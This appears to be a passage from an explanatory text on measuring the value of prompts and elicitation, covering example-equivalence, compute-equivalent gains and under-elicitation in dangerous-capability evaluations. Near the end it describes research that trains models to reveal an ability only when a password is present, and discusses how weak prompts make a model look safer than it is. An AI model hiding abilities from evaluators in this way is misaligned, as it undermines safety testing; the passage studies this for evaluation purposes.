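Suppose the version with a head needs 200 examples to reach 70% accuracy and 600 to reach 80%, while the version with a prompt needs 100 and 300. The prompt saves 100 examples at 70% and 300 at 80%. If the curves are straight between those points, the prompt is worth the average saving, 200 examples.

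Le Scao and Rush ran this on eight classification tasks. They also tested a control in which random first names replaced the answer words, so the model had to learn that, say, "Tom" means true. The table shows five of the tasks, with standard deviations from repeated runs.

| Task | Value of the prompt, in examples | Value with random names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
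| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (another small test like MNLI) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

The prompt was usually worth hundreds of training examples, but on WiC the model with a classification head needed less data. Nearly all of the prompt's value depended on meaningful answer words on CB, but almost none did on MNLI, where most of the benefit came from the rest of the set-up. With thousands of examples, the model could learn what arbitrary names used as answer words stood for. On nearly every task, changing the prompt's wording affected results less than random variation between training runs.

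A prompting gain worth thousands of labelled examples can still be a tiny gain in accuracy if the learning curve is nearly flat, as it can be on a dataset like MNLI, which has 392,702 training examples. CB has only 250, so 90 examples are more than a third of its data. The value in money also varies. At the 43 cents per labelled sentence that Zhang and colleagues cite, the 282 examples for RTE would cost about $120. If each example took two clinicians as long to label as a psychiatric note, they would cost about $4,700.

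The figures don't show how much a prompt helps GPT-4 or any other model whose weights stay fixed, because both of Le Scao and Rush's versions were still learning from labelled examples and the prompt only made that learning more efficient. For a frozen model, the corresponding measure would be the number of labelled examples a fine-tuned model needs to match the prompted one. The 2023 comparison by Ma and colleagues gives a rough idea of that number. The prompted models sometimes beat small fine-tuned models that had one or five examples per type, but were well behind once there were hundreds.

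Even that measure mixes the effect of the examples with what the model learned in pretraining. GPT-4o with 500 examples in its prompt roughly matched a BERT model trained on 14,041 news sentences, a ratio of about 28 training sentences to each prompt example. But much of GPT-4o's advantage comes from pretraining, and it scored 67.5 with no examples.

### Training compute

A developer can also improve a model by training a bigger one, and this offers a way to compare gains on unrelated tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

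1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance p without the technique.
2. Measure its performance p* with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

For example, suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations has an F1 of 70 with a zero-shot prompt and 76 with five examples. A sister model trained with ten times the compute has an F1 of 80 with the zero-shot prompt. If performance rises steadily with each multiplication of compute, then 10 points cost a factor of 10, and 6 points cost a factor of

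C′/C = 10^(6/10) ≈ 4

On this test, adding the five examples therefore raises the score about as much as quadrupling the training compute. In general, if multiplying compute by r adds G points and a technique adds g points, the technique is equivalent to multiplying compute by r^(g/G).

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, without running experiments of their own, for cases where a smaller model with a technique outperformed a larger one without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as the gain. On SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and worked examples in the prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter model without them. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the gain is above 175 / 6.7 = 26. This is a lower bound because GPT-3 had no larger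 version, so the researchers couldn't find the size at which a model without examples would match the smaller model with them.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer, compared with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, SuperGLUE | above 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Few-shot prompt, two other question sets | about 2 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought, many benchmarks | above 9 | up to 10 times |
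| A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers, school mathematics | above 26 | 200 times |
| An agent that searches over many attempts, programming | above 10 | about 80 times |

With chain of thought, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without it on some tests. The larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters, so it needs about nine times as much compute to write each token. But if a chain of thought makes answers ten times longer, the small model with the technique costs about as much per question as the large model without it. The technique saves a developer the large expense of training the bigger model, but a hospital paying per token might see no saving.

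### Where the compute conversion breaks down

These lower bounds are rough and can be too high. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark, and the researchers who introduced a technique may have chosen benchmarks on which it did well. The largest PaLM was also trained on too little data for its size, so it was weaker than its compute would suggest, which inflates the estimate for chain of thought.

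When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, which probably had a better balance of size and data, the gain from chain of thought was only 1.2 to 2.0 on seven of eight question sets. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, it was 0.05. The 175-billion-parameter model did worse on AQuA than the 52-billion one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and matched higher scores to less compute. The formula therefore turned an improvement into a gain below 1, which they call meaningless.

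The estimate can also be misleadingly high. If ten times the compute adds 2 points instead of 10, the 6-point gain in the earlier example is equivalent to 10³ = 1,000 times the compute, although the technique is no more useful. For PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text and combined with majority voting, the same kind of calculation gave 1,200,000 times the compute on competition mathematics and 6 times on school mathematics. A very high value may therefore mean mainly that larger models were barely improving on that test.

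A value of 1 means that the prompt adds nothing, so p* equals p and C′ equals C. A harmful prompt gives a value below 1, as the five worked examples that lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA would. *PlotPick* (2026), which describes a tool for reading numbers off scientific figures, reports a case close to 1. Its first version reported a gain of 1 to 3 points from a detailed prompt on questions about charts, but this gain resulted from scoring errors. With corrected scores, the detailed prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by −0.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by −0.4, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The comparison used only one run per prompt.

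A gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C), so that a better method needs only C / f(C) of training compute to match what the old method achieves with C. Suppose that, with a certain technique, a model trained with C matches an unaided model trained with 10C, but matching an unaided model trained with C still takes C/2. The technique is worth a factor of 10 if we measure how much more compute would replace it, and a factor of 2 if we measure how much compute it saves. Davidson and colleagues point out that both definitions are legitimate and that they agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

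Multiplying the gains of several techniques is no safer. A few-shot prompt at 26 and a chain of thought at 9 would together be worth 234, but the techniques often fix the same errors, and Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns. The gains can't be calculated for most of the models in recent extraction studies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute.

### Eliciting an ability or creating one

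A larger training run can give a model abilities that no prompt would bring out of a model from a smaller run, even though comparing a prompt with a larger run suggests that the two do the same thing. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) draws this distinction for post-training, the training done after a model has learned from large amounts of text. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts and computation. It calls training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set.

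The distinction needs the word "practically", because a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability. For many kinds of post-training, Li and Liu describe the ideal result as a reweighting of what the model did before:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(R(y) / β)

Here R(y) is the reward for the answer y, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. For a rare answer to overtake a common one, its reward advantage divided by β must exceed the natural logarithm of the common answer's old probability divided by the rare answer's. Suppose a model writes *severe headache* 80% of the time and *headache*, which the annotators want, 20% of the time. The logarithm of 4 is 1.4, so a modest reward advantage is enough. If the model writes *headache* once in a thousand times, the threshold rises to 6.9, and if it never writes *headache*,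 no reward is enough.

This explains how a benchmark score can jump without the model gaining any new ability. A model that finds the correct answer in one attempt out of fifty will usually fail on a single try, but after training it may succeed nearly every time. Li and Liu contrast this with tasks where the model has to complete a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or work with several tools. For those tasks, training also needs something that changes which attempts the model makes, such as a search procedure, a checker for partial solutions or feedback from a real environment.

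They expect the objection that reinforcement learning has plainly produced new abilities in mathematics and programming. They reply that it can contribute, but that the credit belongs to the whole system, including the search and the checker. Ordinary fine-tuning can likewise teach a model abilities it lacked, if the examples come from a stronger model or a search. A higher score after training therefore doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or became better at using one it already had.

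Li and Liu write about training, but their test is useful for prompts too. If a hospital runs its zero-shot prompt fifty times on a note and three runs produce the right record, a better prompt or a vote with a good selection rule can probably elicit it. Annotation conventions complicate the test. The model can easily write *headache* and only needs to be told that the annotators want it. If the hospital files rashes under an internal code such as SK-114, the model will almost never write that code until the prompt includes the code list, and then it will do so reliably. Li and Liu count new information among the things that extend what a model can do, so a prompt that contains the code list does more than elicit abilities the model already has.

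Measurements suggest that post-training both elicits abilities a model already has and adds new ones. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a model always solves them, solves them only when given more compute, or never solves them. On one benchmark, the base version of Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, always solved 0.5% of the tasks and solved another 90.0% only when given more compute. After post-training, it always solved 83.2%, and the share it never solved stayed at about 10%, so the gain was almost entirely elicitation. On a tool-use benchmark, the share it never solved fell from 53% to 26%, so the model did become able to solve some new tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, that share rose from 22.0% to 45.4%. Evidently, a model made more consistent can also lose solutions that it used to find by trying several times.

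Repeated attempts are an imperfect guide to what training will achieve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs that started from two small models, on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems, but the patterns of improvement for the two models correlated at only 0.25. What training can fix therefore seems to depend mostly on the starting model, as one would expect of elicitation. Yet the starting model's success rate, even combined with other signals available before training, explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one model and 24% for the other. Fine-tuning might therefore still work for a hospital that gets no correct record in fifty runs.

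### Under-elicitation in safety tests

A poor prompt makes extraction less accurate, and someone usually notices. In a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a poor prompt makes the model look safer than it is, which evaluators call under-elicitation. A developer might release the model because of the result, and users with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning could then get it to help with an attack.

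METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how much elicitation can change a test result. It ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a broken one. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had further trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%, about the same gap as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

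The experiment suggests that it's hard to improve much on a model its developer has already trained well as an agent. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the first gap. It could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, which may understate the second gap. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a poor choice of program can also lower a score.

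Because evaluators can't try everything, Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, with protective measures applied at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite as an example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. To allow for a later gain equivalent to 10 times the training compute, developers would apply the safeguards to models trained with a tenth of the compute at which they expect the dangerous ability. Choosing the factor takes judgement, since the estimates above range from about 1 to more than a million, depending on the test.

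### How much effort an evaluation needs

In its guidelines for eliciting abilities, METR (2024) gives evaluators a stopping rule instead of a number of hours. Evaluators work on practice tasks, sort the failures by cause and then run the real test. They should fix every spurious failure, meaning one with an easy fix unrelated to ability, such as a program that cuts off the instructions or a model that refuses on ethical grounds. They should make a serious attempt to fix real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, on the practice tasks, but count them as failures if they recur in the test. Trade-offs fall between these two categories, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another.

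Evaluators can stop when they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either all the major types of failure or the five most important ones. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR describes this procedure as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested.

METR's list of spurious failures includes token limits that stop a run too early, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's invalid answers in the relation extraction study by Christou and Tsoumakas were probably spurious. Under METR's rules, Christou and Tsoumakas would have raised the limit and rerun the model instead of leaving it out.

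*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a checklist that covers setting a proper baseline, running a pilot, keeping test data out of development, fixing egregious failures and trying all the prompting techniques that might help. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successes, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI estimates that elicitation is worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but says the methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

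In practice, the effort has taken weeks at most. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the agent programs for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and less on the others. More effort doesn't always help. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own coding agents, got no more out of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 than its standard programs did. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote supporting programs for weaker ones, typically testing them only five times on a small validation set. Further testing brought no clear benefit, and the strength of the model writing the program mattered more.

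An outside evaluator also depends on the developer. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and about the abilities OpenAI expected the model to have. As a margin, METR aggressively extrapolated the model's results six months ahead, and on that basis it judged the risk from further development to be low unless progress broke sharply from the trend.

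Checking whether elicitation has succeeded is difficult because nobody knows a model's true limit. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, avoids this problem by training models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the ability is there, so they can see which techniques recover it. A technique that works on these models may still miss an ability that is hidden for other reasons.

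### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Newer models need less help with reasoning and format, so elicitation might matter less each year. Starace tested a version of this idea on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered each question with three scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's steps and tools. The first scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting in a simple loop, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before starting.

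Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, against 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28 points exclude runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, and all models ran without reasoning, so part of the gap may not apply to normal use. Still, the results contradict the idea that elicitation matters less as models get better.

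The number of tokens a model may use also matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
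|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

In the top two rows, the spread in gains between models was nearly as large as the average gain. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate their performance more than that of older models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over the budget and comparing generations of models at the same budgets.

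These scores show what a model can reach, which is the right measure for safety. A user would see less of the benefit, because the models could submit answers repeatedly and a run counted as successful if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. A hospital extracting data from new records has no such feedback and has to choose one answer.

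Estimates of the yearly gain are much less solid than these experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that prompting, tools and other techniques applied after pretraining triple efficiency each year, on top of the growth in training compute. It notes that nearly all the techniques it covers date from 2022 and 2023. The few-shot and chain-of-thought gains that later shrank date from the same period.

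Under-elicitation also affects published research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between what models can do when used well and what academic papers report, which can arise from publication delays, limited access to models and incomplete reporting. For example, in the comparison where a half-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4 at relation extraction, GPT-5.4 had only a minimal prompt, so its score is better read as a lower bound on its ability.
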